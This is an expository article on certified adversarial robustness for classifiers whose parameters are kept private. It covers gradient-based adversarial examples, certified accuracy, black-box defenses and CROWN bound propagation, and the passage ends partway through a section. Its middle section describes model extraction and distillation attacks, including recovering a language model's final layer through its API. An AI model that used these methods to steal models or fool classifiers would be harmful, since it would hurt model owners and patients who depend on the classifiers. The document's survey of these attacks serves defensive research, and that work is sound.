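# Certified adversarial robustness for models whose parameters are kept private

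## Certified robustness and the parties involved

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, with labels such as "panda" or "collapsed lung". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. A small change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make such a network return a wrong label. Researchers in certified adversarial robustness try to prove that no change below a stated size can do this to a given picture. Most methods for producing these proofs use the parameters. Companies that sell access to a classifier often keep its parameters private, so a customer who wants a proof has to get it some other way.

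### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its colour values by one level out of 255, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", although the two photographs look the same to a person. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

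Random changes of that size would have done almost nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the direction of each step from the gradient, which shows for every colour value whether raising it makes the model's error larger or smaller:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the parameters, J the error that training is meant to reduce, and ε the size of the step. They explained the effect by considering one unit in a network that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. This increase can be large even when ε is tiny, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

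Medical image classifiers are just as easy to attack. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained a network to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and it classified 94.9% of the test images correctly. After they changed each image's pixel values by at most 0.02, the network classified none of them correctly.

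### How large is a small change?

The vector δ lists the differences between the altered picture and the original, with one number for each colour value. Two measures of its size are most common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

Researchers usually scale colour values to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a radius of 0.5 under ℓ∞ would let an attacker turn any picture into uniform grey, while under ℓ2 it limits the combined size of the changes across the whole picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. At 0.5, the figures are half as large: an attacker could change a single value by about 127 levels out of 255, a hundred values by about 12 levels each, or a thousand by 4 each. An attacker who changed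 all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture equally could change each by only a third of a level. The panda attack changed every value by one full level, which gives it an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, so a guarantee at radius 0.5 would not have covered it.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the usual perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. On ImageNet, which has full-size photographs in a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255.

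Neither norm captures everything an attacker might do. Finlayson and colleagues also pasted a conspicuous patch onto their X-rays, which again reduced accuracy to zero. Such a patch is far outside any radius in common use. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resistance to norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and describe even this limited problem as "largely unsolved".

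### Empirical and certified defenses

A defense is empirical if the evidence for it is that known attacks fail. The most successful empirical defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is training and adds them to the training set. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a standard set of attacks on each model. On its list for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, an undefended network labels 94.78% of clean images and 0.0% of attacked ones correctly, while the best defended model labels 93.68% and 73.71% correctly. Defense usually lowers clean accuracy by more than this 1.1-point difference. Across 186 adversarially trained models, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than in undefended networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the test setting.

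The 73.71% can only go down, because it is the share of images on which these particular attacks failed, and a better attack may succeed on some of them. Another model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks, but a further attack lowered that to 73.10%. A third model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Older defenses often fared much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defenses from one conference and finds that seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. The usual attacks follow gradients, so they failed, and the defenses looked strong. Adversarial examples still existed, and attacks that worked around the broken gradients found them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

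Cohen and colleagues describe this history as a "cat-and-mouse game", which certified defenses attempt to end. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every change within the radius, including changes that no existing attack would find. One entry on the RobustBench list, a small five-layer network from 2020, has been tested with attacks and also certified. It classifies 32.64% of images correctly under attack, and a proof guarantees 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%.

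### Certificate, certified radius, certified accuracy

A certificate for a classifier g at an input x is a proof that

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R.

The number R is the certified radius, and it can be interpreted only together with the norm used to measure it. Most methods are conservative, so R may be smaller than the real distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a method may fail to certify an input that is safe. Some certificates are also statistical. Cohen and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which answers with the class a model gives most often when random noise is added to the input, and their certificates have at most a 0.1% chance of stating a wrong radius.

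A certificate guarantees that the answer is constant. It does not guarantee that the answer is right, since a model can be wrong about an X-ray and stay wrong for every small change to it. The usual score for a whole test set therefore asks for both. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius above r:

CA(r) = (number of inputs i with ŷᵢ = yᵢ and Rᵢ > r) / N

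where yᵢ is the true label, ŷᵢ the classifier's answer and N the number of test inputs. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) builds its score for smoothed classifiers from the same quantities. Five invented X-rays show how the count works:

| X-ray | True label | Answer | Certified radius (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | collapsed lung | collapsed lung | 0.9 |
| B | healthy | healthy | 0.6 |
| C | healthy | healthy | 0.3 |
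| D | collapsed lung | healthy | 0.8 |
| E | collapsed lung | collapsed lung | no certificate |

Ordinary accuracy is 80%, since only D is wrong. Certified accuracy is 60% at radius 0.25 (A, B and C), 40% at 0.5 (A and B) and 20% at 0.75 (A only). D never counts toward certified accuracy, however large its radius, because its answer is wrong. E's answer is correct but isn't certified at any of these radii.

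Measured certified accuracy also falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius. The classifier that reached 49% had an ordinary accuracy of 67%.

### Owner, defender and attacker

Suppose a hospital pays a company to read its chest X-rays. The hospital uploads an image, and the company runs a classifier on its own servers and sends back an answer. The classifier is the target model, and the company is its owner, the party that holds the parameters and decides who may see them. The hospital is the defender, because it wants a guarantee that slight tampering with an image cannot change a diagnosis.

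*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the same position for any user of a public image-recognition service who finds it accurate on ordinary pictures and wants robust predictions from it, but has no access to the underlying model. The paper also mentions a case in which the model's owner is the defender, where a provider would like to offer a robust version of its service without maintaining and retraining a second model. That provider can inspect its own network, whereas the hospital cannot inspect the company's if the company refuses to share the parameters, for instance to protect its training data.

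The attacker is anyone who can alter an image before it reaches the model and who gains from a wrong answer. For the hospital, the attacker might be an outside clinic that sends in scans and earns money from the operations that follow. Finlayson and colleagues describe several such motives in American health care. A dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure could alter photographs of moles so that an insurer's classifier approves surgery, and an insurer could alter images of the eye so that fewer patients qualify for an operation it has to pay for.

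Much of the literature uses "black-box" to describe the attacker's view of the model. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), for example, is about a defense that adds very faint noise to each input. The noise disrupts attackers who rely on queries, but it does not stop an attacker who has the parameters. In work on black-box defense, the term describes what the defender can see, and the attacker may well know more. A former employee of the company could have a copy of the network that the hospital has never been allowed to inspect.

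An attacker can also do harm without the parameters. Finlayson and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture as their X-ray model, built adversarial images against the second network, and fed them to the first, whose accuracy fell to 15.1%. Keeping the parameters private therefore gives the hospital weak protection and blocks most of the ways it could prove robustness itself. A certificate, if the hospital can get one, holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every change within the radius.

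### Levels of access

How much the defender can do depends on what the owner lets through.

| What the defender gets | What the defender can do with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | Compute bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer, and train defenses with exact gradients |
| Scores for every class | Estimate gradients by changing an input slightly and measuring how the scores move |
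| Top label only | Count the labels that noisy copies of an image receive, which is enough for a certificate by randomized smoothing |

White-box access means access to a model's parameters and gradients. With query-only access, the defender can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be full sets of scores or single labels. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) allows either kind of output in its definition of a query.

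A query usually reveals more when the model returns scores than when it returns only the top label. If the hospital slightly brightens one corner of an X-ray, the score for "collapsed lung" might drop from 0.912 to 0.911, which tells the hospital something about the gradient. The top label would almost always stay the same, so a hospital that saw only the label would learn almost nothing from the query.

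White-box access does not always include permission to change the model. In Salman and colleagues' white-box experiments, the defender can read the whole network and compute gradients through it but may not retrain it.

### The problem of black-box defense

In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) formalized the hospital's problem. They asked whether a defender, given a black-box model f, can use only input and output queries to construct a defensive operation R such that the resulting model R(f) withstands adversarial attacks. The attacks are input changes within a norm ball, meaning up to a fixed size in a chosen norm. The model f may be a classifier or a network that reconstructs images.

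Zhang and colleagues considered two candidates for R. One is adversarial training of the whole model, which has given the best robustness so far but has to adjust the parameters of f, so it is out of reach. The other is to put a new component D in front of the model and leave f alone:

R(f)(x) = f(D(x))

The defender owns D and can train it freely. Here D is a denoiser, a network that removes random noise from an image, and smoothing the combined system provides the certificate.

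Any guarantee obtained this way applies only to R(f), as Salman and colleagues point out for their method. The company's classifier remains as fragile as before. The hospital is protected for images that pass through its own component, but this doesn't protect another customer who sends images straight to the company.

Zhang and colleagues also ruled out surrogate models, which are networks that the defender holds and uses in place of the target model. Salman and colleagues had used them to handle the black-box case. Choosing a suitable surrogate requires some knowledge of the target model's type and purpose, which a defender without medical expertise may lack. Reconstructing a model from its answers takes a very large number of queries, even for a task as easy as reading handwritten digits. Besides preserving secrecy, Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining, because medicine already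 has a great many trained models for different diseases, and retraining each of them for robustness would be impractical even with every owner's consent.

Later work has not always kept this setting. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) keeps it, allowing the defender only input queries and output feedback. In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense*, the owner again withholds both parameters and training data, but the defender may use queries to train a surrogate of the target model, to which it then has white-box access.

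## Why model owners keep parameters private

Papers on black-box defense mostly take it for granted that owners won't share model details. Zhang and colleagues write that owners may refuse to share them to protect their privacy. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* mentions owners' "privacy and security concerns". Each paper covers the point in one sentence and gives no example.

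### Evidence that owners withhold parameters

In its technical report on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, OpenAI withholds details of the model's size, architecture, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Google's report on its PaLM 2 model also withholds size and architecture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) quote both reports in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They take OpenAI's first reason to mean that such models are expensive to train, and the second to mean that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

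Companies that host smaller models have varied more in whether they share parameters. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five services that train a model on data the customer uploads. BigML and PredictionIO let customers download the finished model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered only queries, so customers could not see the parameters of models trained on their own data.

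None of these documents is about medical image classifiers. It is still plausible to assume that the company that reads the hospital's X-rays would refuse to share its model's parameters, but how plausible depends on its reasons for refusing.

### Leakage of training data

Training fits a network's parameters to its data, and an attacker can sometimes work back from the model to that data. Zhang and colleagues cite one such attack, model inversion, which Fredrikson and co-authors described in 2015. The attacker starts with a blank image and changes it step by step to raise the model's score for a chosen class. With the parameters, the attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each colour value. The finished image shows what the network associates with the class. In a face-recognition system, where each class is one person, the image may resemble that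 person's face. The X-ray classifier has only two classes, each learned from many patients, so inversion would more likely produce a generic image of a collapsed lung than any patient's actual scan.

*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* names membership inference as another concern for model owners. In this attack, the attacker already has a record, such as a named patient's X-ray, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on than about new ones, so unusually high confidence suggests that the X-ray was in the training set. If the owner trained the model only on X-rays of a tuberculosis clinic's patients, the attacker has learned something about that patient's health.

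Some older kinds of model, such as kernel logistic regression, classify a new input by comparing it with stored training examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that a copy of a kernel logistic regression model revealed significant information about individual training records. Neural networks do not store their training data in this form.

Keeping parameters private protects against some of these attacks more than others. Tramèr and colleagues note that many inversion attacks work better with the parameters, so withholding them makes inversion harder. But the simple version of membership inference needs only a score, which the company may already be sending to its customers.

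### Medical privacy law

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that has trained a model to predict patients' risk levels. According to the paper, the hospital cannot disclose the parameters because disclosing them might reveal health information and so violate HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. The paper makes this claim in one sentence and cites no legal text.

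A law on patient data restricts the release of a model's parameters only to the extent that someone could recover patient data from them. If queries to the model can also reveal whose data was in the training set, the law would restrict the query service for the same reason.

Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, cite the General Data Protection Regulation as a limit on sharing the user's input data, but describe the parameters as intellectual property. For a hospital that buys its X-ray readings from a company, privacy law may therefore be a bigger obstacle to uploading the X-rays than to receiving the parameters. That obstacle would be a problem for every defense that works through queries.

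### Loss of commercial value

A company that charges per query loses income if a customer can copy its model and stop paying. In 2016 Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models that customers offered to one another. Sending a customer the parameters would give them the whole model, but even without the parameters, a customer can try to reconstruct the model from its answers, a technique called model extraction.

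For simple models, extraction is a matter of solving equations. Logistic regression multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β. For a model with 100 inputs, 101 random queries will almost always determine all 101 unknowns.

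Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then attacked them as an outsider would. They copied two logistic regressions and two decision trees. Each copy took between 650 and 4,013 queries and between 70 seconds and 35 minutes, and agreed with its original on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price, 4,013 queries would have cost about $2.

Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer of several commercial language models. The last step of such a model multiplies h internal numbers by a matrix W to produce l scores, one for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, whose parameters are available to researchers, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 while l is 32,000. The lists of scores therefore have only h independent directions. An attacker who collects the lists for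 more than h random prompts can find h, because every list after the first h is a combination of earlier ones. A standard factorization of the collected lists then recovers the layer up to a change of coordinates, as W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

The attack recovered the last layers of OpenAI's models ada and babbage for under $20, and OpenAI confirmed that the sizes it found were exact. For two versions of GPT-3.5, Carlini and colleagues measured only the size and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. They saw no obvious way to go beyond a single layer. Earlier methods that recover whole networks had worked on small ones. Commercial language models are orders of magnitude larger, contain components those methods cannot handle, and return scores of limited precision. These models also take words as input, and an attacker cannot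 change a word by a tiny amount to see how the output responds. That obstacle would not protect the X-ray classifier, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that other researchers have extracted prompts and the procedure by which a model chooses its next word.

However, a competitor can copy much of a model's ability without its exact parameters by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its language model Claude. It counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million of the exchanges by MiniMax. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven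 laboratories based in China. OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Both the counts and the attribution to particular laboratories come from Anthropic, though it says industry partners corroborated some of the attribution. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading developers distill their own models into cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where "industry standard practice begins". Anthropic bases the distinction on authorization, objecting to covert copying through false accounts that violates its terms of service and regional restrictions. A defender who builds a surrogate of the company's classifier from its answers is also distilling it, and would need to check whether the contract allows that.

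Keeping the parameters private protects the exact network better than it protects the network's abilities. Anthropic never released Claude's parameters, but Anthropic says competitors still extracted some of the model's most valuable abilities.

### Easier attacks

An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient for an image directly, while one who doesn't has to estimate it from changes in the model's scores. For a 224 by 224 colour image, changing one colour value at a time takes 150,529 queries for a single gradient, one for the original image and one for each value. Practical attacks change many values at once in random directions and accept a rougher estimate. Zhang and colleagues write that attacks of this kind can be as effective as the best white-box attacks.

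Secrecy thus makes attacks take more time and resources without removing the adversarial examples, much like the defenses that relied on useless gradients. Some owners still benefit from making attacks harder. Tramèr and colleagues call confidentiality critical for spam and fraud filters, because someone who learns how a filter works can often evade it. A filter's operator may also notice a sender who tries thousands of variations, although Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often get past systems that look for suspicious query patterns.

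For developers of general-purpose language models, safety also includes preventing the misuse of copies. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development, and that publishing these models multiplies the risk. This concern hardly applies to a narrow model, such as one that can only distinguish collapsed lungs from healthy ones.

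### Limits on what the model returns

Because queries reveal so much, owners also restrict the answers. The obvious step is to return only the top label, without scores. Tramèr and colleagues still extracted models from such answers that matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with scores.

Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their attack before publishing it, and both companies changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. The attack used one option that showed the probabilities of the most likely words and another that let the user raise or lower the score of any word. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the second option, forbidding the use of both together, adding noise to the scores, or limiting how often a user can adjust scores for the same prompt. Each of these changes would make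 the service less useful to honest users, some of whom adjust scores to control what the model writes.

By 2026 the leading developers were also protecting their models' reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before its final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that tried to make OpenAI's models reproduce this hidden text. According to Anthropic figures reported by 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new measures cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent.

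许 reports that because of these measures, some developers had to update their software, a small share of legitimate requests is blocked by mistake, and customers now pay for blocked requests too. Anthropic also says it gave up substantial revenue by turning distillers away, which is stronger evidence of an owner's reluctance than a sentence in a research paper.

A defender who can only send queries depends on the same outputs that owners restrict. The method in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense* trains its denoiser using the target model's class probabilities, and *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense* trains its surrogate to match the target's scores. If the company returns only labels, neither method can run as described. Rounding scores to two decimals also causes trouble because it hides small changes. If brightening a corner of its X-ray lowers a score from 0.912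 to 0.911, the hospital sees 0.91 both times and learns nothing about the gradient. It could make a larger change to the image, but its gradient estimate would then be less accurate.

Randomized smoothing needs only labels, so it still works when the owner rounds or hides the scores. But it needs many noisy copies of the same image, and a query limit restricts how many the hospital can send. Those copies could also look like a distillation attack. Anthropic lists huge volume concentrated in a few areas and highly repetitive structure among the signs of such an attack, and a hospital certifying its X-rays would produce both. An owner who looked for the same signs in an image service would have to know the hospital's purpose in advance to tell certification from an attack.

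### The cost of retraining

The same papers give a second reason, unrelated to secrecy, for leaving the target model unchanged. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each attack step on each batch of images requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

Zhang and colleagues object to retraining the many medical models that researchers have built from hundreds of brain-imaging datasets. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense* also argues against retraining complex models trained on large numbers of MRI and CT scans. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense* adds that defenses that require retraining need powerful graphics processors and expert knowledge, which a hospital may not have.

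This obstacle would remain even if the company gave the hospital its parameters. An owner that defends its own models also faces it.

Two facts weaken the argument. Researchers have developed forms of adversarial training that need less computation, several of which Zhang and colleagues cite. And a defense that trains a new denoiser or surrogate for every target model also requires computation, as well as queries to the model. Defending a hundred models would mean training a hundred such components. The saving is clearest when one component can serve many models without further training.

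### The case for releasing parameters

Outsiders can check a model with public parameters without asking anyone. Carlini and colleagues first tried their attack on six such models, from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families, and compared the extracted layers with the real ones themselves. For OpenAI's commercial models, they needed permission before they began and relied on OpenAI to confirm the results. At the company's request, they left the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models out of the paper.

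Keeping parameters private also makes robustness claims harder to check. A hospital with the parameters could compute certificates for its own X-rays and recompute them whenever a better method appeared. Without them, it has to trust the company's tests or rely on what it can establish by querying the model. Outsiders have already found many broken defenses in this field. Zhong and colleagues write that regulators and customers increasingly demand formal guarantees, and that giving users or auditors full access is one way to provide them.

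The case for keeping parameters private is stronger for some models than for others. Publishing a classifier trained on public photographs would not expose any patients, so its owner has mainly commercial reasons for secrecy. An owner with sensitive training data could let an outside evaluator examine the model under supervision instead of publishing it. OpenAI and Google could tighten their query services after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, but an owner who publishes parameters cannot recall the copies that other people have already downloaded.

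## How white-box certification uses the parameters

If the company gave the hospital its parameters, the hospital could run a verifier on each X-ray. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a radius, and tries to prove that no change to the image within that radius alters the network's answer. The leading verifiers use linear bound propagation, which bounds a network's outputs by passing linear inequalities through its layers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the version that many later verifiers build on.

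### The margin between two classes

Each layer of a simple network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then replaces negative results with zero:

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾) = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾)

The first input h⁽⁰⁾ is the image x. The parameters are the weights W and the biases b. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

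The margin between the winning class c and another class j is the difference between their scores, f_c(x) − f_j(x). The prediction stays the same as long as the margin over every other class stays positive. A verifier therefore computes a lower bound on each margin that holds for every change to the input within the radius ε. If all these bounds are positive, together they form a certificate. The X-ray classifier has two classes, so it has one margin to bound per image, while an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes has 999.

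### A worked example

Suppose the company's network had only two inputs and two hidden units:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

margin = ReLU(z₁) − 0.5·ReLU(z₂)

The first layer has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, the last layer has the weights 1 and −0.5, and all biases are zero. For the input (1, 0.5), z₁ is 1.5, z₂ is 0.5 and the margin is 1.25. An attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.3, so x₁ can range from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8.

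CROWN first bounds the input of each hidden unit. The sum z₁ is smallest when both inputs are smallest, and ranges from 0.9 to 2.1. The difference z₂ is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, and ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. This step uses the first layer's weights because their signs determine which inputs the attacker should raise and which it should lower.

Next, CROWN replaces each ReLU with straight lines. Since z₁ is always positive here, ReLU(z₁) is simply z₁. But z₂ can have either sign, and the graph of the ReLU bends at zero. CROWN therefore uses a line that lies on or above the graph over the whole range from l = −0.1 to u = 1.1:

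ReLU(z₂) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z₂ − l) = 0.917·z₂ + 0.092

It can also draw a line below the graph. The choice between the two depends on the sign of the weight that follows. The margin subtracts half of ReLU(z₂), so a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on ReLU(z₂). This gives

margin ≥ z₁ − 0.5·(0.917·z₂ + 0.092) = z₁ − 0.458·z₂ − 0.046

The right-hand side still contains hidden values. Backward substitution removes them by inserting the first layer's formulas, which means reading its weights a second time:

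margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.458·(x₁ − x₂) − 0.046 = 0.542·x₁ + 1.458·x₂ − 0.046

The right-hand side is now a linear function of the input. Both coefficients are positive, so its minimum is at the corner (0.7, 0.2), where it equals 0.625. In general, the minimum is the function's value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which here is 1.225 − 0.3 · 2 = 0.625. For an ℓ2 radius, the coefficients' ℓ2 norm replaces that sum.

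Since the lower bound of 0.625 is positive, the network is certifiably robust at this input for radius 0.3. The true minimum is 0.65, at the same corner. There z₂ is 0.5, but the straight line allows 0.55, and half of that difference accounts for the 0.025 gap between the bound and the true minimum.

A cruder method, interval bound propagation, keeps only the range of each unit and would give 0.9 − 0.5 · 1.1 = 0.35. It combines the lowest z₁, which needs x₁ = 0.7, with the highest z₂, which needs x₁ = 1.3. Linear bounds are tighter because they track how both units depend on the same inputs.

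A deeper network needs the same steps many times. Zhong and colleagues describe CROWN as a forward pass with a backward pass inside it: to bound the units of layer k, the algorithm substitutes backward from layer k to the image, using the ranges it has already found for the layers in between. At each layer ℓ on the way back, an expression A·z⁽ˡ⁾ + d, with coefficients A and a constant d, becomes

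(A·W⁽ˡ⁾)·h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + (A·b⁽ˡ⁾ + d)

so every weight and bias up to layer k enters the result.

| Step | Parameters the step reads | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each hidden unit's input | Weights and biases of that layer and all earlier ones | z₁ from 0.9 to 2.1, z₂ from −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Replace each ReLU with lines | Signs of products of later weights, which decide between the upper and lower line | ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.917·z₂ + 0.092 |
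| Substitute backward to the image | All weights and biases | margin ≥ 0.542·x₁ + 1.458·x₂ − 0.046 |
| Minimize over the allowed changes | None beyond the coefficients already found | margin ≥ 0.625 |

### Why queries cannot supply these numbers

A hospital with query-only access to the small network would see at most the margin. A query at (1, 0.5) would return 1.25, but not the hidden values 1.5 and 0.5, their ranges, or the coefficients 0.542 and 1.458.

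The hospital could instead look for the smallest margin by trial. The four corners of the allowed square have margins of 0.65, 0.95, 1.5 and 1.85, and 0.65 happens to be the true minimum. But nothing in the answers proves that. A second network could have three more hidden units and subtract 20·t from the margin, where

t = ReLU(x₁ − 0.75) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.85) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.95)

This term is zero except when x₁ lies between 0.75 and 0.95. All five queries used 0.7, 1 or 1.3 for x₁, so the second network would have given the same five answers. Yet at (0.85, 0.5) its margin is −0.825, which makes that point an adversarial example. Estimating the gradient at (1, 0.5) would not help, because the two networks have the same gradient there. With more queries, a dip would have to be narrower to go undetected, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further knowledge of the network.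 Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier, the majority vote over the network's answers on noisy copies of the input, whose answers cannot change so abruptly.

One verifier, SobolBox, treats a network as a black box. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. It competed in the 2026 round of a yearly verification contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A proof needs a range that contains every possible output, but the range found by sampling lies inside the true range, so SobolBox's developer calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound". It did well on some networks with two to five inputs, although the organizers penalized two of its answers on one set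 of five-input networks. It accepts at most 21,201 inputs, far fewer than a full-size photograph has.

CROWN's bounds cannot be determined from a network's outputs alone, even if the output for every input is known. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same output for every input but more of its hidden units can take either sign. The rewritten network is harder to verify, although no query could distinguish it from the original.

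Knowing the architecture without the weights helps only with preparing for certification. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that generates a verification program from the architecture alone. The program works for any weights, so a hospital that knew the architecture could generate it in advance, but would need the company's weights to run it.

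### Exact verification and relaxation

The gap between the bound of 0.625 and the true minimum of 0.65 did not prevent certification at radius 0.3, but it grows with the radius. For any radius ε from 0.25 to 0.75, the formulas above give a bound of 1.375 − 2.5ε, while the true minimum is 1.25 − 2ε as long as it stays positive. CROWN can therefore certify the input only up to a radius of 0.55, although no adversarial example exists below 0.625. At 0.6, for example, the network is robust because the true minimum is 0.05, but CROWN cannot show this because its bound is −0.125. In Song and colleagues' version, the program returns "robust" when the bound is positive and "unknown" otherwise.

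An exact verifier would handle the two signs of z₂ separately. If z₂ is positive, ReLU(z₂) equals z₂ and the margin is 0.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂, which is at least 0.05 at radius 0.6. If z₂ is negative, ReLU(z₂) is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. Both lower bounds are positive, so the input is certifiably robust after all.

With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, so ten units can produce 1,024. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on the hardest instances. Exact methods are complete, so given enough time they either prove robustness or find a counterexample. Relaxations such as CROWN are faster but incomplete. They are still sound, meaning that they never certify an input that has an adversarial example within the radius.

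In 2018, Zhang, Weng and colleagues illustrated how much faster it was to bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example than to find that example exactly. Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours to find it for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. CROWN computed a lower bound on the distance for a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

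Many current verifiers combine the two approaches in a method called branch and bound. They first compute linear bounds. If these are too weak, they split an undecided unit into its two cases and compute tighter bounds for each. They repeat this until they have settled every case or run out of time. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), leading verifiers usually remain sound but incomplete for large networks.

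### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The organizers of VNN-COMP give each verifier the complete network as a file, along with a property to prove or refute and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring rules, which award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, deduct 150 for a wrong answer, and give zero for "unknown". α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026.

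In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Its results on some of the networks show how much difficulty varies:

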